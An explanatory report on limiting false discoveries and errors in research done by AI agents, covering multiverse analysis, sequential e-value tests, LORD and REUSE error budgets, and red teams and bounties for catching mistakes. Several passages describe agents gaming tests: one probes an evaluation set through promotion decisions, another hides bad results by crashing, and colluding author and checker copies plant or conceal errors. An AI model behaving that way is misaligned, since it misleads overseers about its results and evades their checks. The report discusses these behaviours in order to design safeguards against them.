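A single model also produces only some of the defensible analyses. All of Gao and Xiao's Opus agents used one kind of measure for market efficiency, while 87 per cent of their Sonnet agents used another. None of the 150 agents used a method of measuring change that 58 per cent of the human finance teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. A narrow spread may therefore mean only that the agents share habits. Gao and Xiao recommend combining options from several models, but these can still omit an approach that a specialist would consider obvious.

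### Choices missing from the list

Many studies of this kind describe each analysis using a fixed list of choices, such as which variables it adjusts for. Bertran and colleagues extracted 1,120 decisions from one group of their agents, and 33 per cent did not fit the study's list. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to find the choices without such a list. A language model extracts each decision from an analysis's code and write-up, merges decisions that do the same thing under different names, and groups decisions that are alternatives to each other. A person settles doubtful cases.

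They applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the agents' analyses of the red-card data and 19 by the original human teams. It found 317 points at which analyses could differ, most of which came up in only a few analyses. Of the most common points, 60 per cent had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' curated list. Between 7 and 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the write-up.

ForkSCOPE's map is approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the final grouping on identical input, the number of choice points varied from roughly 281 to 317. The common ones were much more stable. All 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one full run reappeared in a second. The estimate of undisclosed decisions is less certain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the analyses.

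### Does the spread say anything about the truth?

Researchers disagree about whether the estimates in a multiverse mean anything apart from the choices that produced them. Steegen and colleagues did not intend the method to yield a single verdict, whereas Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint test. Linde and colleagues agree with those who think each estimate has to be read together with the choices behind it. They warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume the most common estimate is the most likely to be true. An estimate may be common only because the researcher listed many similar ways of getting it.

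The dispute became heated over a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg objected that many specifications were poorly justified, for example because they violated the statistical method's assumptions. Removing most of these made the estimates more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that their method helps researchers see which assumptions matter most, a more modest claim than their first. Adding poorly justified specifications can therefore make a sound result look doubtful, as well as make a weak result look robust.

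Linde and colleagues are right that counting paths can't establish the size of an effect. In the blood-pressure trial, we have no particular reason to think the average of all eight estimates is correct. If dropping patients is a mistake, the four paths that keep them are better evidence than all eight together. Even a joint test helps only if the analyses don't share a flaw. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published claim, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

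The spread is still useful for judging how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. For another of the ten papers, all 216 analyses found an effect in the published direction, so the direction didn't depend on a lucky choice among them. The typical effect was about half the published size, because the agents left out control variables that had failed the study's own checks. The m-value is useful in a similarly limited way. A low value is a reason to ask why the researcher chose an unusual analysis, though she may have a good answer. Even with a high value, the result may be false, since every analysis in the set may share the same error.

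### What an agent's report should contain

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish multiverse results with any analysis by an AI agent, and to disclose the exact prompts as they would code and data. To let readers judge the headline result of the blood-pressure trial, a report would contain the following.

| What to report | In the blood-pressure trial |
|---|---|
| Every path run | All eight results, and any others the agent tried and abandoned |
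| Rule for admitting paths | Who listed the options and when, what counted as a duplicate, and why any path was left out |
| Prompts | The full wording, including any stated belief or hoped-for result |
| Position of the headline result | A drop of 3.3 points, the largest of eight estimates and the only significant one, with an m-value of 0.25 and a joint p-value of 0.15 |

The list of paths should come from the trace log and the code, because write-ups leave out many decisions. Balaji and colleagues found that about 64 per cent of the decisions in agents' code could be recovered from the write-up alone, compared with about 53 per cent for people. With the complete list, a reader who disagrees with the admission rule can apply a different one and recalculate where the headline result falls.

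## How can false discoveries be limited when an agent never stops testing?

A complete list of analysis paths helps readers judge a finished study, but an agent may never finish. It can keep collecting data, testing new ideas and reusing the same test set for as long as its operator pays for the computing. This creates three problems, each of which needs its own remedy. If an agent repeatedly checks one experiment and stops when the result looks good, the result will often look good only by chance. If it tests one hypothesis after another, it will accumulate false discoveries even if it tests each one properly. And if it tries many ideas on the same test set, it can use each result to fit its next idea to those particular data.

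### Checking until the result looks good

In optional stopping, a researcher decides when to end an experiment based on the results so far. Simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed that this produces extra false positives, and more looks at the data make the problem worse. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of the increase in 1969. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives their figures for equally spaced looks, and the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives the figure for ten looks.

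| Looks at the data, each at the 5 per cent level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

The organisers of a drug trial may look at the data a handful of times, while an agent can easily look 1,000 times.

If the researcher knows in advance how many times they will look at the data, a stricter significance threshold solves the problem. McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten looks brings the overall false positive rate back to 5 per cent. But an agent with no planned end can't set its threshold this way, because it doesn't know how many looks it will take. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant threshold works for a test with no limit on its running time.

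When an agent always stops at the first significant result, its unreported tests affect how often the results it reports are false, which is what the person receiving them needs to know. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that optional stopping inflates the error rate, but it interprets the 5 per cent differently. It argues that the error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, so earlier tests she left out do not affect it.

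### Betting against chance

An imaginary bet can be the basis for a test that stays valid however often the agent checks the results. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a new program is better than an old one. It tries both on fresh tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. If the programs are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any remaining task.

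The agent starts with $1 and bets 40 per cent of its money on the new program each time, at even odds. A win multiplies its money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the programs are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1, so the agent can't expect to make a profit.

| Tasks on which the programs differ | Money if the new program wins 70% | Money if it wins 50% |
|---|---|---|
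| 10 | $2.28 | $0.42 |
| 20 | $5.18 | $0.17 |
| 30 | $11.80 | $0.07 |
| 40 | $26.88 | $0.03 |

The money is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. A large e-value is evidence of an effect, as a small p-value is. If the programs are equally good, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The agent can therefore check after every task, stop as soon as it has $20, and still keep its false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent, as long as it sets each stake before it sees the next result.

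*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) confirmed this in a simulation. It compared two groups with the same 10 per cent success rate and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 1,000. The error rate rose quickly with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such data, but stayed within its limit with e-values.

An agent that is free to stop at any time needs more data than one that plans a single test. If the agent had planned from the start to test once, after 30 tasks, its 21 wins would have given p = 0.02. Its $11.80 after the same 30 tasks corresponds to a p-value of 1/11.80, or 0.085, so it has to continue.

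E-values also let an agent combine experiments. Researchers often run a second study because the first looked promising, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) calls optional continuation. P-values from such studies are awkward to combine, but e-values from separate data can simply be multiplied. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

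e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and two such experiments give 5 × 5 = 25, enough to pass the $20 mark. A p-value of 0.05 becomes only 2.2.

The same approach works for experiments that never close. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial design in which the researcher can add or drop treatments at any time, as long as each decision depends only on data already collected. Every treatment has its own bet, and a control group always takes part. In simulations, this design was as powerful as a trial with a fixed protocol for adding and dropping treatments, and it needed fewer participants.

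### A budget for significance

In a finished study, the usual way to limit false discoveries among many tests is the Benjamini-Hochberg method from 1995. To keep the false discovery rate at 5 per cent among m hypotheses, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. She finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as discoveries.

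This correction for multiple testing requires having every p-value first. Suppose the smallest of an agent's five p-values is 0.009. It passes, because its limit is 0.05/5 = 0.01. If the agent then tests 95 more hypotheses and finds nothing, the limit falls to 0.0005 and the result no longer counts as a discovery. By then, the agent may have spent a week building on it.

Online methods decide on each hypothesis as its p-value arrives and never revise the decision. In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, the agent starts with a small significance budget. Every test uses some of the budget, and every discovery adds to it. The budget grows with discoveries because the aim is to limit the share of discoveries that are false, so an agent that has made many discoveries can make a few more mistakes and stay within the limit.

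Sargsyan, whose sandbox hides held-out data from an agent's code, uses a version by Javanmard and Montanari called LORD, short for "Levels based On Recent Discovery". It sets the threshold for test number t as

threshold = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × [sum of γ(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries]

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the initial money, and τ is the number of the test at which an earlier discovery occurred. The γ values are shares that decline over time and add up to at most 1. In Sargsyan's settings, they start at 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099. With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, five proposed improvements to a model that classifies wines are treated as follows.

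| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different type of model (RBF kernel) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescaling the data | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Tuning regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Another type of model (polynomial kernel) | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Selecting fewer features | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

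The threshold for the second test is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00247. Without the discovery just before it, the threshold would have been 0.00006. The p-value of 0.048 would pass an ordinary test at 0.05 but is far above 0.00247. It would also fail under Benjamini-Hochberg, where the limit for the third smallest of five p-values is 0.03. Sargsyan made up these p-values to show how the method works.

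Sargsyan also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 found 64 per cent of the true effects, but 41 per cent of the discoveries were false. LORD found 29 per cent of the true effects and kept the false discovery rate at 1.1 per cent, which was stricter than necessary because the target was 5 per cent. An agent would therefore report about 128 true discoveries and 90 false ones using the ordinary threshold, compared with about 58 true ones and, on average, fewer than one false one using LORD. A later version, LORD++, gives larger rewards for discoveries after the first.

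### The price of a long dry spell

The thresholds become very small if the agent goes a long time without finding anything. The table shows, for Sargsyan's settings, how much data an ordinary comparison of two averages would then need to reach a power of 0.8, relative to a single test at 0.05.

| Test number, with no discoveries so far | Threshold | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 2.6 times as much |
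| 10 | 0.000019 | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 0.0000021 | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 | 0.00000019 | 4.7 times |

The threshold falls more than a thousandfold between the first test and the thousandth, but the amount of data needed for each test less than doubles. An agent that gets its data from cheap simulations can probably generate the extra data. A medical researcher who needs four times as many patients may not be able to recruit them. Meeting the threshold is also harder when data are limited and each hypothesis needs its own portion, as in Sargsyan's system, because the portions shrink while the stricter thresholds require more data.

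Those separate portions are needed because LORD's guarantee requires the p-values of false hypotheses to be independent of the other p-values. A method called e-BH uses e-values instead, and its guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related. An agent that has tested K hypotheses accepts the k strongest if each has an e-value of at least K / (α × k). With ten hypotheses and a target α of 10 per cent, a single discovery needs an e-value of 100, while five discoveries need 20 each.

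Madras and colleagues tried e-BH on language models that search for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. Without statistical control, 40 to 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false. With e-BH, the rate fell to around the 10 per cent target, but the searches found on average 36 per cent fewer true patterns with the same number of queries.

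### One test set and many questions

An agent that reuses a test set can fit its ideas to that set without seeing the answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with answers set by coin toss, so no method can be expected to score better than 50 per cent. The agent submits 200 sheets of random answers and learns only each sheet's total score. About half the sheets score above 500 by luck. The agent combines these higher-scoring sheets by taking the majority answer to each question, and the combined sheet scores about 60 per cent. On 1,000 new questions, the same method would score about 50 per cent.

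Counting the tests is not enough to correct for this. The standard corrections assume that the agent chose its candidates without using the test data, but the combined sheet depends on those data through the 200 scores.

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout. When the agent asks how well an idea works, a program compares the idea's results on the development data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, the program returns the development result, so the agent learns nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed the same year for machine-learning competitions, reports a new score only if that score clearly beats the previous best. Submitting the 200 random sheets would then mostly yield no useful feedback.

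Reusing benchmarks has often done less damage in practice than it could in theory. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, but they study self-improving systems, where the damage may be worse. Such a system repeatedly changes its own prompt, code or settings, tests the changes on a benchmark, and keeps whatever scores best. They call the decision to keep a change a "promotion", and a promotion is false if the change does not improve performance on new tasks from the same source.

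### REUSE

The REUSE method gives the agent as little information as possible. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes. A separate program compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed evaluation set and reports only which change it promoted, if any. The agent never sees scores or individual answers.

This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. Suppose the program has consulted the evaluation set t − 1 times and made p promotions. Those promotions could have happened at any of these consultations, and each could have selected any of K candidates, so the number of possible histories is

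C(t − 1, p) × K^p

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p consultations out of t − 1. For each history, the agent's next candidates depend only on its development data and its own random choices, and not on the evaluation set. An ordinary test of those candidates is therefore valid. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE makes the threshold strict enough to cover all of them. Each comparison receives an error budget of

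α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

These budgets sum to at most α over every history, candidate and consultation. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate, which would allow a small share of false promotions.

The test is the same as in the betting example, but without the bet. The program counts the tasks on which the two systems differ and calculates how likely the new one would be to win at least as many of them as it did if both were equally good. Half of the budget goes to this test and the other half to estimating the improvement's minimum size.

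Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect,

√(2 × d × ln(2 / budget) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ and n is the number of tasks. The table assumes one candidate per consultation and d = 0.1.

| Consultation | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Error budget | Smallest gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks |
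|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5th | 3 | 4 | 0.00002 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 200th | 3 | 1,293,699 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

An agent that rarely consults the evaluation set can therefore detect much smaller improvements. With eight candidates at each consultation instead of one, there would already be 2,048 possible histories by the fifth.

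### Fewer false promotions

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that predicts the type of forest cover from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the prediction method. All the systems could use 20,000 development examples. The researchers used another 50,000 examples, which no system ever used, to judge whether each promotion was real. They ran every method 30 times. These are some of the results with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

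| Promotion rule | Promotions | False | Share false | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, building on any of the four best versions ("Elite") | 429 | 89 | 20.7% | 6.7 points |
| Highest score, building on the current version | 390 | 75 | 19.2% | 7.0 points |
| Significance test at 0.05 | 193 | 4 | 2.1% | 6.5 points |
| Significance test at 0.05 / 1,600 | 38 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 points |
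| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 0% | 7.0 points |

REUSE avoided false promotions without reducing the final gain, but the experiment doesn't show that counting histories prevented them. The rule that divided 0.05 by 1,600, the number of possible comparisons, doesn't count histories. Its agent also made no false promotions, even though it saw the evaluation scores. With 10,000 examples, that agent gained 6.9 points, close to REUSE's 7.2.

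Much of REUSE's advantage with 2,000 examples probably came from consulting the evaluation set less often. Its agent collected improvements on the development data and submitted a version only when that version looked clearly better there. In a separate set of ten runs, it submitted about four times per run. A variant of REUSE that consulted the evaluation set in every round still made no false promotions, but it made only 30 true ones in 30 runs.

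The final test still mattered when the development data were poor. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that reached the final test and made 47 promotions, none of them false. The same system without the test made six false promotions.

False promotions also did little harm to the final result. The system that always kept the highest score on the current version made 75 false promotions and still matched REUSE's final result. They would matter more if each promotion became a published claim or later work relied on it.

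The experiment covers one dataset and a weak proposer. A more capable agent could deliberately search for weaknesses in the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent can do this even if it learns only which changes were promoted. It submits changes with useless components and combines the ones that get promoted, as with the sheets of random answers. They also show that, for a broad class of promotion rules, the agent will eventually get a useless change accepted unless the threshold rises with the number of promotions, so hiding the scores is not enough without the budget.

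### Ways around the guarantee

All these guarantees depend on the p-values or e-values being valid, and LORD cannot detect when a p-value comes from a faulty test. The faulty test in Sargsyan's original harness gave three of the wine improvements p-values below 0.0001, which easily passed LORD's strict thresholds.

The budget must also cover every test. If an agent runs 20 separate tests of a useless idea and submits only the smallest p-value, the chance that it reports one below 0.0001 is about 0.002, which is 20 times the chance used to set the budget. Sargsyan's controlling program runs the test, compares the p-value with the threshold and updates the budget in one operation, so the agent can't use the held-out data without a deduction. If the agent's code crashes, the program records no result. An operator should still deduct from the budget for any crash after the code has reached the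 held-out data, or the agent could discard bad results by crashing.

Sargsyan used a proof-checking program to confirm much of the mathematics, but not the full guarantee for thresholds that rise after each discovery. The system relies on Javanmard and Montanari's original proof for that guarantee, and the proof again requires independence.

Finally, the promotion decisions must be the agent's only source of information about the test data. REUSE requires an evaluation set that played no part in the agent's development, which rules out a public benchmark that the model saw in training. An operator can also break the rule by looking at the hidden scores, seeing that the agent does badly on one kind of task and rewriting its prompt. The next candidates then depend on more than the promotion decisions, so the count of histories is wrong.

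### One budget for many agents

An agent that has used most of its error budget would benefit from restarting with a new budget. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, each with its own budget of 5 per cent, and none of their hypotheses is true. On average, up to five agents would report a false discovery, even though each had kept to its limit. The same would happen if the operator restarted one agent 100 times with a new budget each time.

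Each dataset therefore has to have a single budget, and whoever controls access to the data has to track how much of it has been used. In Sargsyan's system, the controlling program does this, handling one hypothesis at a time. Sargsyan notes that testing several in parallel would require other methods, since one agent may start a test before another's result is known. Sandoval and colleagues build on existing methods of this kind.

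Dividing the budget among several agents only slightly raises the smallest gain each can detect, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the budget. If ten agents share one evaluation set under REUSE and each receives a tenth of the 5 per cent, the smallest detectable gain at the fifth consultation rises from 3.4 to about 3.7 points. This works only if the agents don't tell each other which changes were promoted. If they do, each agent's candidates depend on the others' decisions as well as its own, and the controller has to treat them as one large search with a single history.

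False discoveries are difficult to limit with public data, since anyone can download a benchmark and test on it without telling anybody. The owner of a benchmark could keep the answers on its own server, require agents to submit their systems there, and count every submission against a common budget. When the remaining budget is only enough to detect implausibly large improvements, the owner has to collect new data.

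## Do error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaboration find what reviewers miss?

An error budget protects against chance findings only if each test is sound, and a single bug in the analysis code can invalidate every test. Peer reviewers rarely catch such bugs, because they work unpaid and usually see neither the data nor the code. So some scientists have paid critics to look for errors, or designed studies with rivals who want to prove them wrong.

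### A bounty on published errors

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper that encouraged austerity policies in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation in their spreadsheet left out 5 of the 20 countries they had meant to include. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake but stand by their overall conclusion. The psychologist Malte Elson uses this case in Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) to argue that finding errors in research shouldn't depend on luck.

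Elson and his colleagues at the University of Bern launched the ERROR project in February 2024. It pays reviewers to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, for mistakes in code, statistics and citations. A university fund provided 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) for 100 reviews over four years.

| Who gets paid | Swiss francs | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Up to 1,000 | Checking the paper |
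| Reviewer | Bonus of up to 2,500 | Finding errors, with more for serious ones |
| Author | 250 | Answering questions and supplying data |
| Author | A further 250 | A review that finds only minor errors or none |

ERROR has had more trouble finding willing people than finding money. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and received permission to review 17. Few authors replied, and some who did had lost their data or could not legally share them. Reviewers need technical expertise and no ties to the authors, and many who qualify are junior researchers who could harm their careers by criticising senior ones. By a later count, ERROR had completed nine reviews and had eight more under way. Elson said many of the people he invited declined, or agreed and then stopped answering.

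In the first review, Russ Poldrack of Stanford University found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96 per cent chance that his dataset still contained at least one undiscovered error.

In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they want to learn how common errors are and whether paying to find them is worth the cost. Nine reviews are too few to answer either question. Authors who agree to a review are also probably more confident in their work than those who ignore the invitation, so even 100 reviews would probably underestimate how common errors are in the literature.

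### A red team for a finished manuscript

A red team is a group of people hired to attack a project in order to improve it. In 2020, Nicholas Coles and three colleagues let five outsiders attack their psychology manuscript before they submitted it. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe how they and the other organisers picked the five at random from 22 volunteers, one for each of five kinds of expertise. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks to work, with full access to the materials, data and code.

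The organisers also promised a charitable donation for every critical error. A major problem that might invalidate the study's inferences was worth $100, a minor problem with reproducing the results $20, and any other small problem $10. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, a neutral arbiter, read each report and the authors' response and decided what counted.

The critics filed 107 reports, which Arslan reduced to 18 distinct critical issues, five of them major. Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a manipulation the experiment depended on. The other three were a flawed power analysis, a misreported statistical test in the supplement and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors postponed submission and began a new study to address some of the issues. Fees and donations came to $1,660, or $332 per major issue.

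Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that a red team is feasible. They had one manuscript and no ordinary reviews to compare, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the five major problems reviewers would have missed. The critics also started after the data had been collected. The organisers write that a red team would ideally criticise every step from the start, when the authors can still fix a faulty manipulation without rerunning the study.

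### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, which requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

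In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while scanners or implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity. Proponents of both theories had approved the criteria for passing and failing, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

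| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it vanishes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the image's duration, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both responses |
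| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

An exploratory measure of the third prediction fitted the workspace theory better. But only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that mattered for integrated information theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and that theory's supporters blamed their failed prediction on this sparse coverage. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner.

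Outsiders criticized the study before it appeared. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in 2023. He objected that the team had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

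The critics' objection to the test has some merit. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where in the brain each theory expects consciousness to arise, and that a theorist could change the location and keep the mathematical core. Two rivals can therefore agree on a test that a third party would reject. Still, supporters of both theories had publicly committed to predictions that then failed, and a peer reviewer cannot obtain that kind of commitment once the results are in. The project took 42 scientists about seven years. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan for a further test in monkeys and mice.

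### Incentives for critics and authors

Few people look for errors in a stranger's work without being paid. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan says he posted an anonymous form for reporting mistakes in his papers. He received only one submission, though it was a good one that led to a correction, and he then offered money for error reports.

If critics earn money for each error, they have a reason to report trivial ones. Both ERROR and the Red Team Challenge therefore combined a fee for the work with bonuses that rose with the seriousness of the error. In the Red Team Challenge the bonuses were donations, and they may not have mattered much, since the critics said in interviews that the donations had hardly motivated them. Its organisers decided against rewarding critics with co-authorship, because a critic who hopes to be an author has a reason not to report errors that could stop the paper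 from being published.

An author and an ERROR reviewer could in principle collude by exaggerating a flaw and sharing the reviewer's bonus. When the reviewer finds a serious error, the author forgoes 250 francs and the reviewer can gain 2,500. But the project looks for reviewers without conflicts of interest, and an author would probably not accept a retraction for a share of 2,500 francs.

That risk to reputation also helps explain why so few authors take part. ERROR offers them at most 500 francs to risk having a published paper retracted. Coles had more to gain because he learned about the problems in time to keep them from being published.

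### People against ChatGPT

AI systems could make error-hunting much cheaper if they were good at it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

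| Average per team | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found significantly more major errors, meaning those that could in theory affect the paper's claims, than either of the other groups. The differences in minor errors were small enough to be due to chance. The average team missed about 85 per cent of the known errors, and AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only ones. The AI-led teams didn't raise noticeably more false alarms, so their main weakness was overlooking errors.

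These results are a poor guide to current systems. The teams worked between February and November 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which they used only through a chat window. Agents running newer models can catch serious errors. In Gao and Xiao's 2026 reanalysis of finance research, Claude auditors caught such errors in 49 papers. But Gao and Xiao did not give human teams the same task, so we don't know whether people would still find more, or how many errors the auditors missed.

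### Two checkers that each miss 30 per cent

An operator can add checking agents as fast as it adds research agents. Whether a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors and two checkers each miss 30 of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so nine errors survive. If their misses are fully correlated, all 30 survive and the second checker was a waste of money. In between,

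share missed by both = 0.3² + correlation × 0.3 × 0.7

Correlated checkers also give the operator false confidence. A common way to estimate how many errors remain is to compare the errors two checkers find. Suppose each finds 70. If 49 of these are the same, the second checker seems to catch 70 per cent of errors, so the total should be about 70 / 0.7 = 100. But if correlated checkers find the same 70, the second seems to catch everything, and the operator concludes that no errors remain, even if both missed the same ones.

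| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Found only by the second checker | Total estimated from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 17 | 92 |
| 0.77 | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong together, whatever their blind spots.

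*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Besides the shared errors, weak models probably lowered the vote's accuracy.

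None of these studies asked models to find errors in research, so 0.77 is only an illustration for that task. An operator can measure the figure directly by planting known errors in papers and recording which ones each checker misses. The results may still overstate how well a checker performs if it is built on the same model as the research agent that wrote the paper. If the agent picks the wrong statistical test because its model misunderstands the test, another copy of that model will probably approve the choice, even though it might easily spot a planted typing error. The operator should therefore include mistakes that the research agent has actually made.

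### Bounties on agents' work

The main obstacle for ERROR is getting authors to consent, and this problem largely disappears when the author is an agent. Its operator can hand over the data, code and trace log of every project, and nobody has to risk their career by criticising a senior colleague. The operator could also bring in a red team before each experiment, since an agent can produce a critique in minutes.

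Trivial claims would become a bigger problem with AI checkers, because one agent could file thousands of reports. Arslan had to judge 107 reports to identify 18 critical issues. The operator could charge the checker for every rejected report, or require it to submit a short program that demonstrates the error and can be run automatically.

Collusion between agents also needs a different safeguard, because an agent has no reputation to lose in a retraction. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model together, one as author and one as checker, and rewards the checker for finding errors but deducts only a tenth as much from the author for making them. The pair gets more total reward if the author plants errors for the checker to find. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to deduct at least as much from the author as the checker gains. That penalty could teach the author to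 hide its errors, so the checker needs access to files that the author can't alter.

### What critics can and cannot see

| Fault | Bounty on a published paper | Red team before submission | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code or misreported number | Can find it with the data and code | Can find it with the data and code | Finds it only if someone checks the code |
| Flawed experiment | Can report it, but too late to repair the study | Can stop publication, or repair the design if called in early | Can repair it if one of the rivals notices |
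| Prediction too vague to fail | Unlikely to look for it | May question it | Forces both sides to be specific |
| Invented data | Finds it only if the numbers look odd | Finds it only if the numbers look odd | Makes it harder, because neutral teams collect the data |
| Discarded runs | Cannot see them | Cannot see them | Cannot see them unless the teams log every run |

A critic who has the complete files for the run an agent submitted still can't see the runs the agent discarded. Choosing critics from ten different companies wouldn't help, because none of them would have the discarded runs either.
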